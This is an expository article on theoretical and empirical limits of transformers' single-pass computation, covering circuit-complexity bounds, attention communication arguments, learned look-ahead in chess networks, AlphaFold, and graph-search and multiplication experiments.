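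Excluding these problems at logarithmic precision requires assuming that TC0 is smaller than some class that contains it. TC0 is contained in NC1, which is contained in L, the class of problems solvable with working memory proportional to log n. L is contained in P, and P in NP.

| Problem | Enough to exclude it from TC0 |
|---|---|
| Composing permutations of five objects, or evaluating a Boolean formula | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
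| Deciding whether a chain of two-way links connects two points | TC0 ≠ L |
| Evaluating a circuit | TC0 ≠ P |
| 3-SAT | NP is not contained in TC0 |

Each assumption in the table follows from the one above it, so excluding 3-SAT requires only the weakest assumption. The exclusion also follows from P ≠ NP if the network uses the same weights at every input length, or from the assumption that NP is not contained in P/poly if it uses different weights at each length. It could hold even if P equalled NP, because the fastest algorithm for 3-SAT might take polynomial time but need a long series of steps.

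In a related argument, Peng and colleagues conclude that transformers with any number of layers can't perform several basic computations that multi-step tasks, such as logic puzzles, depend on. Their argument relies on an assumption about memory that they compare to P ≠ NP. Like the conclusions from the table, theirs applies only to large enough instances.

The AC0 bound rules out every problem in the table without an unproven assumption, because each includes parity as a special case and AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. For example, composing permutations gives the parity of a string if each one is written as 21345 and each zero as 12345. The result is 21345 if the number of ones is odd. However, the conclusion holds only for inputs too long for the network to count with its fixed precision.

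### The state of proofs about majority circuits

TC0 is a small class, but theorists have struggled to prove that any natural problem lies outside it. In July 2026 Krishnan and Mossel called proving superpolynomial lower bounds for general TC0 circuits a central open problem. They noted that researchers lacked strong bounds even for circuits with three levels of threshold gates, which are majority gates whose inputs can have different weights.

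Hatami, Hoza and colleagues (2022) matched the best lower bounds then known for specific functions and circuits with more than two levels. To compute these functions on n input bits, a circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1+γ) wires, where γ shrinks exponentially as d grows. If γ were exactly 2⁻ᵈ, the bound at depth 10 for a million input bits would be only about 1.4 per cent above a million. Slightly stronger bounds might be enough to separate TC0 from NC1. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that TC0 ≠ NC1 would follow if such bounds held for an NC1-complete problem at every depth, with γ shrinking as slowly as desired.

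*Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) raised the ten-year-old lower bound for two-level threshold circuits from just under n² gates to nearly n^2.5. It derives the new bound from an algorithm that analyses such circuits faster than trying all inputs. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) also derives lower bounds from algorithms. One of its theorems shows that a slightly faster way to certify that a circuit never outputs 1, together with a condition on algebraic circuits, implies that some problem needs circuits of nearly the maximum size. But both results concern problems that seem much harder than anything in NP, so they don't rule out solving 3-SAT or permutation composition at constant depth.

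In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found one reason for the slow progress. Many lower-bound proofs identify a property that random functions usually have, that functions with small circuits lack, and that a program can check quickly from a full table of the function's values. Krishnan and Mossel explain why such a proof, called "natural", probably can't work against TC0. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed functions that TC0 circuits can compute but that appear random to every fast test, provided that certain problems in number theory are hard. A natural proof against TC0 would supply a fast test that distinguishes these functions from random ones. A proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 therefore has to use a different kind of property, unless those problems are easier than cryptographers think.

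Krishnan and Mossel avoid the obstacle by requiring exact real numbers as output. Their function takes n bits and multiplies the square roots of some of the first n primes, with each bit determining whether one prime is included. A feed-forward network of depth n + 1 and constant width can compute it exactly. They proved unconditionally that a network of depth d and width w can do so only if wᵈ is at least on the order of 2ⁿ. For 1,000 bits and 100 layers, that requires a width of only about 1,024. The bound also no longer applies if the output is rounded, because a TC0 circuit can compute the answer to any polynomial number of binary digits.

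The results of autumn 2026 appear to have left these questions open. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists better bounds for depth-three circuits and a proof that parity lies outside QAC0, a quantum counterpart of AC0, among OpenAI's October results. None of its forty families of computer science results has a title about separating TC0 from NC1 or NP. The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November is more closely related, because a Boolean version of it would show that polynomial-size circuits of depth (log n)² can't count the solutions of 3-SAT formulas, which would put the counting problem outside TC0 as well. But Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algebraic result doesn't imply the Boolean one, since algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean circuits.

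*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) gives neural networks as an example of how little theorists understand computation. A proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that every possible set of weights fails on some NP problem, and according to the article, no good approach to this is in sight. The article also argues that P ≠ NP could be true while neural networks and SAT solvers work well on the problems people care about.

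### How much one token can learn from the others

A different kind of proof counts how much information attention can move, and it needs neither circuits nor unproved assumptions. Peng and colleagues consider a prompt that lists two kinds of facts, such as "the mother of John is Helen" and "Helen is a doctor", and then asks for the profession of John's mother. This task, which they call function composition, takes two lookups, and the second depends on the first.

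"On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture" proves that a single attention layer can't always combine facts from two lists, such as who a person's mother is and when she was born, if the lists are long enough. A layer usually has several "heads", separate attention calculations that run side by side. Let H be the number of heads, d the number of entries in each head's output, and p the number of bits per entry. If each list contains n facts and n·log₂n is greater than H(d + 1)p, the layer gives wrong answers to some prompts.

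The proof treats the layer as a conversation between three people:

1. Faye knows everyone's profession, Grace knows everyone's mother, and Xavier knows only that the question is about John. Faye and Grace can each send messages to Xavier but can't talk to each other.
2. Attention gives John's token a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights. Each sum splits into a part from Faye's facts, a part from Grace's and a part from Xavier's.
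3. Faye can therefore tell Xavier everything that attention would take from her facts by sending d + 1 numbers for each head, or H(d + 1)p bits in all.
4. There are nⁿ possible lists of professions (if there are n professions to choose from), so it takes n·log₂n bits to identify one. With fewer bits, two different lists must produce the same message.
5. Those lists differ about at least one person. If that person is John's mother, Xavier can't tell which answer is right.

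Faye, Grace and Xavier can do any amount of calculation, so the theorem holds however powerful the layer's feed-forward step is. It also shows that if the message is R bits too short, the layer is wrong with probability at least R/(3n·log₂n) for random lists and questions.

The base model of Vaswani and colleagues has eight heads with 64 entries each. With 16-bit numbers, that allows 8 × 65 × 16 = 8,320 bits, and the theorem applies once each list has 855 facts. With 2,000 facts in each list, the layer must be wrong at least 21 per cent of the time. For a layer as large as those in GPT-3, with 96 heads of 128 entries each, the theorem applies from about 14,350 facts per list. Prompts this long are feasible, which makes the bound much more concrete than Hahn's.

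The theorem covers only one-layer transformers. With two layers, John's token can fetch his mother's name in the first and her profession in the second. Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper transformers have a related limitation, and they give examples of language models that fail on much shorter lists. The theorem doesn't apply to those failures, so they need another explanation.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied how many layers a transformer needs for a longer series of lookups. In their task, each lookup, or "hop", finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token after it. In the text "a c b a d b", the first hop goes from the final b to the earlier b and ends at the a after it. The second hop goes from that a to the first a and ends at c.

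One lookup per layer would take k layers for k hops, but a transformer can use fewer layers by working on all positions at once. The first layer finds where one hop leads from every position. In the second layer, each position looks up the hop of the place it points to, so it now holds the result of two hops. A third layer gives four hops, and each further layer doubles the number again. About ten doublings are enough for 1,000 hops, and 20 for a million. Sanford and colleagues conclude that depth proportional to log k is sufficient and necessary for transformers of moderate size.

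Their method compares transformers to computers with limited memory that exchange messages in rounds. A transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate R rounds of such a system, and the system can simulate L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L. Known algorithms for finding which parts of a network are connected can therefore be run on transformers. If connected points are never more than D links apart, a depth proportional to log D is enough. The matching lower bound on depth depends on the conjecture that these computers need on the order of log N rounds to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2.

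In *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024), Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a bound for several layers that does not rely on an unproven conjecture. They showed that a decoder (a transformer in which each token can attend only to earlier ones) with L layers can compose L functions in sequence only if its width grows as some power of the prompt length. With one more layer, a far smaller model is enough. How much the bound limits any particular model depends heavily on the exponent, since the tenth root of a million is only about 4.

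### Long chains and large searches

Most of the problems that depth limits exclude involve no search. A person could compose permutations, follow a series of links or evaluate a circuit with pencil and paper, one step after another, without guessing. Exhaustive search takes an enormous number of steps, but a large enough circuit can run them in parallel.

| Task | Amount of work | Rounds in sequence, standard method | Search |
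|---|---|---|---|
| Compose a million permutations | 10⁶ compositions | 20 | no |
| Evaluate a circuit with a million levels | at least 10⁶ gates | 10⁶ | no |
| Test all assignments to 40 variables | about 10¹⁶ connections | 54 | yes |

TC0 circuits must have constant depth and polynomial size. A problem can therefore be outside TC0 because it needs a long chain of steps, too many gates, or both. If we knew that 3-SAT was outside TC0, we still wouldn't know which of these was the reason.

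Some 3-SAT formulas need a long chain of deductions but no search. A formula that encodes a circuit is an example. Each gate gets a variable, and an "and" gate g with inputs x and y becomes the clauses (¬g ∨ x), (¬g ∨ y) and (g ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y), with a literal repeated in any clause that has only two. Once a solver knows x and y, unit propagation forces the value of g, then the values of the gates that depend on g, and so on to the output. The solver never has to backtrack. If TC0 ≠ P, a transformer with a fixed number of layers must fail on even some of these formulas.

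Extra steps also affect the two limits differently. Li and colleagues proved that a constant-depth transformer can imitate any circuit of size T if it may write T intermediate tokens, so a polynomial number of tokens is enough to evaluate a deep circuit of polynomial size. But if P ≠ NP, no polynomial number of tokens is enough to solve 3-SAT in the worst case. A model's failure to compose permutations in one forward pass therefore isn't evidence that it can't search, since it may only need more steps.

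## Learned shortcuts in place of search

The limits from P ≠ NP and from constant depth apply to networks that have to be right about every input. In practice, a network receives only some of the possible inputs, and people often accept an answer slightly worse than the best one. Training can also do much of the searching in advance. A network may therefore do well on an NP-hard problem even if P ≠ NP.

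### Typical inputs and good enough answers

Average-case complexity starts from a probability distribution over the inputs of each length. A problem is hard on average for that distribution if every polynomial-time algorithm gets a noticeable share of the inputs wrong. Some problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average.

Graph colouring is an example. A graph is a set of points, some of them linked, and deciding whether three colours are enough to give linked points different colours is NP-complete. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair of points is linked. Four points that are all linked to each other need four colours, and since four points form six pairs, any given group of four has a 1 in 64 chance of being fully linked. In a graph with 4,000 points, a program can check 1,000 separate groups of four, and the chance that none of them is fully linked is about one in seven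 million. The program can therefore almost always prove that three colours are not enough. It can check all the groups at once, so even a shallow circuit could do this.

Whether the trick works depends heavily on the distribution of inputs. It stops working when each point has only four or five links, because fully linked groups of four are then rare.

Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP implies that some problem in NP is hard on average. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan showed in 2003 that one common kind of reduction can't be used to prove this for NP-complete problems unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Russell Impagliazzo had earlier used the name "Heuristica" for a possible world in which P ≠ NP but problems in NP are easy on average. The NP-hardness of a task therefore doesn't show that a network must fail at it unless the inputs it receives are also hard. In practice the inputs often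 aren't hard, and Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that current tools often solve or closely approximate practical instances of NP-complete problems, so a proof of NP-completeness is no longer a reason to give up.

Approximation weakens the conclusion in a different way, but for some problems it helps only up to a certain level of quality. If a 3-SAT formula has three different variables in each clause, a random assignment makes each clause true with probability 7/8, so it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average without any search. But Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any larger fixed fraction is NP-hard, even for formulas that have a solution, so beyond 7/8 the approximate problem is as hard as the exact one.

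Amortised search does the searching during training. A slow program first solves many examples by searching. Training then adjusts a network's weights until it predicts the program's results, so that the network can answer new examples without searching. The worst-case limits remain, because the Karp–Lipton theorem applies however the weights were found, even by years of search. Amortised search helps when new examples have something in common with the solved ones.

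### Chess without search

Chess has been the most thorough test of amortised search. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved, without relying on any unproved assumption, that deciding who wins from a given position on an n × n board takes exponential time. A network whose computation grows only polynomially with board size must therefore misjudge some positions on large enough boards. But a standard board has only 64 squares, and a player can be very strong without judging every position correctly.

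In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (earlier titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would take about 24 years to compute one at a time.

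The largest network is a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million weights. It takes a chess position, always encoded as 77 tokens, and one legal move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate of that move's value. A program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times on average, and plays the move with the highest predicted value. These passes can all run at the same time, and the program does not explore the opponent's replies.

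In fast games on Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten points in eleven games. The researchers also ran a tournament between programs and gave each one 10,000 puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the program found the entire sequence of moves.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
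|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 270 million weights | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

The network can't have solved most of the chess puzzles by recalling them, because only 1.33 per cent of their starting positions were in the training data. It nearly matched AlphaZero with search on these puzzles. But it is 412 Elo points weaker than the version of Stockfish it learned from, so it should score only about 8.5 per cent in games against that version.

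A small difference in puzzle performance can become a large difference in game results. A player who makes a losing mistake on one move in a hundred will make at least one in about a third of all 40-move games. An opponent also chooses many of the positions, so the network doesn't face a fixed distribution. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that occasional tactical errors like these may partly explain why the network's Lichess rating was 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs, although the two groups are hard to compare.

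Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported in 2023 that a program they had trained to exploit the superhuman Go engine KataGo beat it in more than 97 per cent of games. So an engine can play extremely well on average and still have weaknesses that an adversary can find.

The chess network's input also left out the history of the game, so it couldn't avoid repeating a position three times, which gives a draw. In easily won positions, it rated many moves as almost certain wins and sometimes kept playing such moves without finishing the game. When it gave each of its top five moves a winning chance above 99 per cent, the researchers let Stockfish choose among them, so the final moves of some games involved search.

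The number of layers also affected performance. Among small networks with equal numbers of weights, the 2-layer network solved 54.7 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, the 4-layer network 40.5 per cent, the 8-layer network 79.5 per cent, the 16-layer network 81.3 per cent and the 32-layer network 79.5 per cent. Serial steps help in chess, but something other than depth limited these networks beyond 16 layers.

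A newer network needs only one forward pass per move, which gives a probability for every legal move. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 191 million weights on games in which an earlier version of Leela Chess Zero had searched 600 positions before each move. The transformer reached a rating of 2374, on a scale that sets the older network at 2299, and used 7.6 billion operations per move instead of 427 billion. Each rating has a margin of error of about 37 points, so the saving in computation is clearer than the gain in strength.

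### Future moves inside the network

A network could reach this level by recognising patterns in the current position or by working out some of the moves that follow. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using a transformer from Leela Chess Zero with the engine's search turned off. The network has 15 layers and treats each square of the board as a token. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version did not.

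In their first experiment, they replaced the vector for one square in one layer with the vector from a slightly altered position, then measured how much this lowered the probability of the correct move. The effect was unusually large for the square where the player's second move from the current position would land. Replacing that square's vector in layer 10 was equivalent to lowering a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the landing square of the player's first move and the altered square, the largest effect for any other square was equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 per cent.

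The researchers also found an attention head that carries information from that future square back to the landing square of the immediate move. They blocked this path by setting just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 per cent. They also trained a simple formula to predict the player's move after next from the network's vectors. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when they used the same method on a network with random weights.

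This is strong evidence that the network computes future moves and uses them in choosing the present one. Jenner and colleagues note that they selected unusually complex positions, followed only one line of play in each, and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is what they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work, finding that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and along several lines of play, though how it does so varies a lot between positions. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, also found largely separate internal pathways for different candidate moves in a Leela network.

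The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied does not search exhaustively. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 22 billion sequences of seven moves. The network has 64 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 49,152 numbers per layer, so it can't keep a separate record of every sequence. Its method must involve learned guesses about which sequences matter.

These guesses sometimes go wrong where a simple search would not. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can deliver checkmate in one move. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and another move 35.8 per cent. A program that tried each legal move and checked for mate would have found the checkmate immediately.

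Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that such failures need not come from a lack of computation. They applied the network's final output step to its earlier layers and found thousands of puzzles for which a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final layer chose another. The signs of look-ahead also appeared in these puzzles. Most of the correct moves involved a sacrifice, and the later layers shifted towards safer play. When the researchers pushed the network's internal vectors away from safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. More layers wouldn't necessarily help here.

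### The forecast about Stockfish

A forecast posted online in 2023 gave beating Stockfish as an example of something GPT models could never do, however large, because a language model cannot search the game tree to any depth. The experiments above contradict this reason, at least for networks trained on chess, which do look some way ahead in a single pass. The forecast itself is harder to judge because the available tests use different kinds of networks and allow them different amounts of computation.

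Networks with the architecture of a language model have beaten weakened versions of the chess engine Stockfish, which has skill levels from 0 to 20. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a model based on Meta's Llama that won 30 per cent of its games against level 10. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with the Gemini architecture, trained purely on text about board games. Its estimated rating was 2923, compared with 2788 for Stockfish at level 10, 3069 at level 15 and 3474 at level 20. This model doesn't search the game tree, but it writes a value for each legal move before it chooses, so its decision takes many forward passes.

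Adding search, with 2,000 simulated continuations per move, closed much of the remaining gap and raised the same model's rating to 3209, slightly above level 19. Monroe and colleagues report that versions of Leela Chess Zero built around their transformer finished ahead of Stockfish in three computer chess competitions. These wins show how strong a transformer can be as part of an engine that searches, but the forecast was about a language model without such an engine.

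General-purpose language models are much weaker at chess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates Lichess ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, even though both models wrote out their reasoning before each move. The paper's own model, which connects a small language model to a Leela network, reached 2697.

Without search, no network in these studies beat full-strength Stockfish, so the forecast has not failed. But none of the studies tested a very large language model that had trained extensively on chess and had to name its move in one pass. Experiments also cannot prove that size will never help. In the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues, increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million weights added 234 points, and a further increase to 270 million added only 40. This suggests diminishing returns for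 that method, but better training could still improve performance, as it did for the later Leela network.

### Folding proteins

Protein structure prediction is another problem with an NP-hardness proof and a very successful neural network. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A simplified version of the problem treats the chain as beads on a grid. Some beads repel water (H) and the others don't (P), and the best shape has the most pairs of H beads that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain. The chain H–P–P–H has no such pair when it is straight and one when it bends into a U. On a square grid, the number of possible shapes grows by a factor of about 2.6 with each extra bead. In 1998, two groups proved that finding the best shape is NP-hard, one on square grids and the other on cubic grids.

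Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of real proteins from their amino acid sequences and similar sequences from other organisms. Its main network has a fixed number of layers and by default runs four times, feeding each output into the next run. For a given input size, the amount of computation therefore doesn't depend on how hard the protein is to fold. In a blind test in 2020, its median error for protein backbones was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångström for the next best method.

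AlphaFold's success doesn't bear on P versus NP. The proofs that protein folding is hard use simplified models that treat a protein as a string of beads, and they cover every possible sequence, including ones that encode difficult logic puzzles. Natural proteins are a tiny, atypical subset. A protein that doesn't fold quickly and reliably is usually of little use to an organism, so evolution tends to remove it. Real proteins fold in microseconds to minutes, far too quickly to try every shape, so their sequences must guide them towards the right one. AlphaFold can learn from this regularity and from the way related proteins vary together.

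AlphaFold also solves a different problem from the NP-hard one. It predicts the shape that experiments would find, not the shape with the lowest energy. The two can differ, as with prion proteins, which can change from their normal shape into a very stable one. To get evidence about P versus NP from AlphaFold, someone would have to translate arbitrary 3-SAT formulas into proteins and read correct answers from the predicted shapes. Those proteins would have no natural relatives, so AlphaFold's training would not prepare it for them. Even the real molecules might get stuck before reaching the lowest energy.

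Some of AlphaFold's weaknesses fit this explanation. Its accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences. Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters reported in 2022 that AlphaFold often predicted nearly the same shape for a protein after a mutation known to disrupt its structure. A method that calculated the physics of each chain afresh should have predicted the disruption.

### Hassabis's conjecture

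Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a general reason for such successes. In his Nobel lecture of December 2024 and a conversation with Lex Fridman in July 2025, he conjectured that a learning algorithm on a non-quantum computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. He argues that natural things have structure because they have survived a selection process. Evolution shaped proteins, weathering shaped mountains, and gravity left planets in stable orbits. A network can learn this structure and use it to avoid a blind search. He accepts that this approach may not help with abstract problems such as factoring large numbers, where there may be no pattern to learn.

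The conjecture is plausible for proteins, but there are good reasons to doubt that it holds for everything in nature. A simple process can produce results that are practically impossible to learn. Naor and Reingold's random-looking functions are an example, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Hassabis can answer that nature doesn't select such functions, but that claim has to be tested for each kind of system.

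Quantum physics creates a more direct conflict. A large quantum computer would be a physical system that could factor numbers far faster than any known classical method. If its output counts as a pattern in nature, the conjecture contradicts the common belief that classical computers can't efficiently reproduce what quantum computers do. If it doesn't count because people built the machine, the conjecture still requires similar quantum processes in molecules and materials to be learnable.

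The word "pattern" is also vague. If a network fails on some natural system, one can always say that the system had no pattern. The conjecture would be easier to test if it specified in advance a class of systems, an acceptable error and a limit on the training data.

### Problems built to resist learning

Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average. A code that an attacker can break for one key in a hundred is insecure, even if the worst-case problem is hard. Designers look for one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no fast algorithm can invert for more than a negligible share of random inputs. If such functions exist, we don't live in Heuristica. Nobody has proved that they exist, since a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Some functions that once looked safe have turned out to have weaknesses.

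Solved examples help little here because changing one bit of a good hash function's input changes about half the bits of its output. The nearest training example therefore contains almost no information about a new case, whereas in chess a similar position often calls for a similar move. The repeated SHA-1 calculation discussed earlier has the same property as a single hash.

Amortised search can still reduce the work of an attack when there is no pattern to learn. Martin Hellman showed in 1980 that, for a function with N possible keys, an attacker can do about N steps of work in advance, as many as a full search, and then find each key in about N^(2/3) steps with N^(2/3) stored entries. For the old American Data Encryption Standard, which has N = 2⁵⁶ keys, N^(2/3) is about 170 billion. This is far smaller than N, but it still grows exponentially with the length of the key.

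Fortnow has long argued that computing is heading for "Optiland", a world with most of the benefits of P = NP in which cryptography still works. In November 2026, on the blog Computational Complexity, he asked what P = NP would let us do, apart from breaking codes, that other methods don't already. His question fits the successes and failures in this section, since learned methods have gone furthest on problem instances with structure, which cryptographers try to remove.

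By contrast, the renamed Blocks World problems that Kambhampati's group gave to GPT-4 are hard because their wording is unfamiliar. A valid plan is always easy to find by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, although finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. A learner that had acquired this procedure in a general form could still use it after reading the new names for the actions.

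### Compiled search or stored answers

Kambhampati argues that when models succeed after training on solved problems, the training has only reduced planning to a memory task. He compares this to the way people turn deliberate reasoning into habit, or "System 2 to System 1". His group's limited experiments with fine-tuning a language model on plans did not improve results significantly.

The reply conflates two possible results of training. A network might store solved cases and adapt the closest one, or it might learn a fast procedure that also works on cases unlike any in its training data. "Compile" describes the second better, since a compiled program still computes its answers. A network with such a procedure can solve some problems without an explicit search, which the argument from equal time per token was supposed to rule out. Kambhampati's demand for a guarantee is a separate matter,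 and the missed checkmate shows that even a very strong network doesn't provide one.

Testing whether a model relies on stored cases or a general procedure requires varying a problem's familiarity separately from the number of steps it takes. For example, a model trained on plans of up to ten steps could be tested on ten-step problems with new names and unfamiliar arrangements, and on twenty-step problems with familiar ones. A model that relies on stored cases should do badly on the unfamiliar problems even when they are short. A model with a general procedure should handle them about as well as familiar problems of the same length, and should fail mainly when a problem takes more serial steps than its layers allow. Researchers could also disable the parts of the network that represent future steps and compare how much this harms performance on familiar and unfamiliar problems.

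The chess results rule out simple lookup, since Schultz and colleagues report that almost none of their model's positions between moves 20 and 50 had occurred in its training data. They also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces at the start but keeps nearly all the other rules. The network of Ruoss and colleagues was 145 points stronger than Stockfish at level 10 in ordinary chess, but only 67 points stronger in Chess960. The model of Schultz and colleagues, which had trained on both games, led by 142 points in ordinary chess and 137 in Chess960. The network of Ruoss and colleagues had therefore learned something that carries over to unfamiliar openings, but part of its strength depended on the kind of position it had trained on.

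## What trained models manage in a single forward pass

The chess networks learned to look several moves ahead, but many habits that involve no look-ahead also help in chess. To measure search on its own, researchers use artificial problems in which no pattern in the question hints at the answer. These experiments also test the particular weights that training finds, which the depth theorems leave open because they cover every possible setting of the weights.

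### Searching a graph from every point at once

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. The input lists, in random order, one-way links between numbered points, followed by a start and a goal. The network's first output must be the next point on a path from the start to the goal. Finding the next step of a proof from a list of "if … then" sentences is the same task, and they got similar results when they wrote the graphs as such sentences.

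One measure of a graph search problem's difficulty is its "lookahead", the number of steps one has to follow to tell the right first step from the wrong ones. If every wrong route ends after two steps, the lookahead is at most 2, however far away the goal is. Graphs with randomly placed links nearly always have a lookahead of 1 or 2. A network trained on 883 million such examples was unreliable at a lookahead of 5, even though some of its training graphs were that hard.

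The researchers therefore built a balanced training set in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple rules of thumb didn't work. A six-layer network trained on these examples was almost perfect on new graphs with up to 41 points, including randomly linked and star-shaped ones. A network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but not longer ones.

To find out how the trained networks did this, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time and recorded the effect on the answer. They found that, for each point, the network keeps a list of the other points reachable from it, and that each layer merges these lists. If point 1's list includes point 3, and point 3's list includes point 5, merging the two adds point 5 to point 1's list. Each merge can double the reach of a list. Sanford and colleagues used the same doubling to follow a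 long series of lookups, but these networks learned it from training alone.

This is a real search in a single forward pass, and the network doesn't need to backtrack because it follows all routes at once. But the search is small. The network has to track at most 41 points, whereas a search on a 3-SAT formula with 40 variables may have to consider about 10¹² assignments.

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starts for each size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs with up to 31 points, larger networks did not reliably need less training to learn the task. Letting the network write out a depth-first search, one visited point at a time, reduced the number of layers it needed to three, but learning still got harder as the graphs grew. All of these networks were tiny compared with a language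 model, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

### Star graphs of a single depth

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a stricter version of the task. A star graph has a centre and several branches, each a chain of m points. The model is given the links in the graph and the last point of one branch, and has to name its first point. Since all branches look alike from the centre, a model that doesn't trace the branch all the way can only guess, and with five branches it would be right a fifth of the time.

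Each model trained on problems of a single depth m, and training rewarded only the final answer. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan had earlier reported that models failed completely on star graphs. Xu and colleagues found that models could learn the task, but only when the branches were short.

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million weights | trained from scratch | 3 |
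| Qwen-2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen-3-32B | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off | examples in the prompt | 7 |

A depth counts in this table even if the model was only slightly, but measurably, better than guessing. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's March 2026 model, reached a depth of 5 without examples in the prompt. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders fine-tune it, so its true limit may be higher.

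Neither the number of layers nor the size of the graph explains these limits. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers but failed on branches of four points, which take only three lookups to trace back from the end. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help. GPT-4o failed on 13-point stars with two branches of six points but solved larger stars with shorter branches.

A better explanation is that training cannot approach the solution gradually. In the experiments, networks first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which amounts to guessing. Some then jumped to perfect accuracy, while the others stayed at chance or memorised their training graphs. Tracing a branch most of the way back to the centre still doesn't identify the branch, so learning part of the method doesn't improve the network's predictions. Jonathan Marcus had raised the same worry about repeated SHA-1.

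The star graphs show unusually clearly the difference between what a network can represent with the right weights and what training finds. Models fine-tuned on depth 5 performed above chance at depths up to 8, although models trained directly on depths 6, 7 and 8 learned nothing. The small transformer couldn't learn depth 4 from final answers alone. But after the researchers taught it to write out the steps and then gradually removed them, it solved two-branch stars of depth 6 perfectly in a single forward pass.

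This also explains why Saparov and colleagues got better results with networks trained on a mixture of easy and hard graphs. Each extra step repeats the same lookup, so a network that has learned to look two steps ahead can extend the method to three. According to Xu and colleagues, small transformers trained on such mixtures are nearly perfect at 15 steps or more. Large language models are also trained on problems of mixed difficulty, so a limit found by training on a single depth may understate what they can learn.

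### Multiplication in 2023

In early 2023, Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list (*Faith and Fate*). GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time. This fell to 4 per cent for four-digit numbers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. On puzzles about who lives in which house, GPT-4 was always right with two houses and two attributes, but only 10 per cent of the time with four of each.

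Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, which included three digits by three and two by four, but it was right 2 per cent of the time on four digits by three. The researchers concluded that the models mostly match pieces of a calculation to pieces they have seen before. For instance, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and models often got such digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong.

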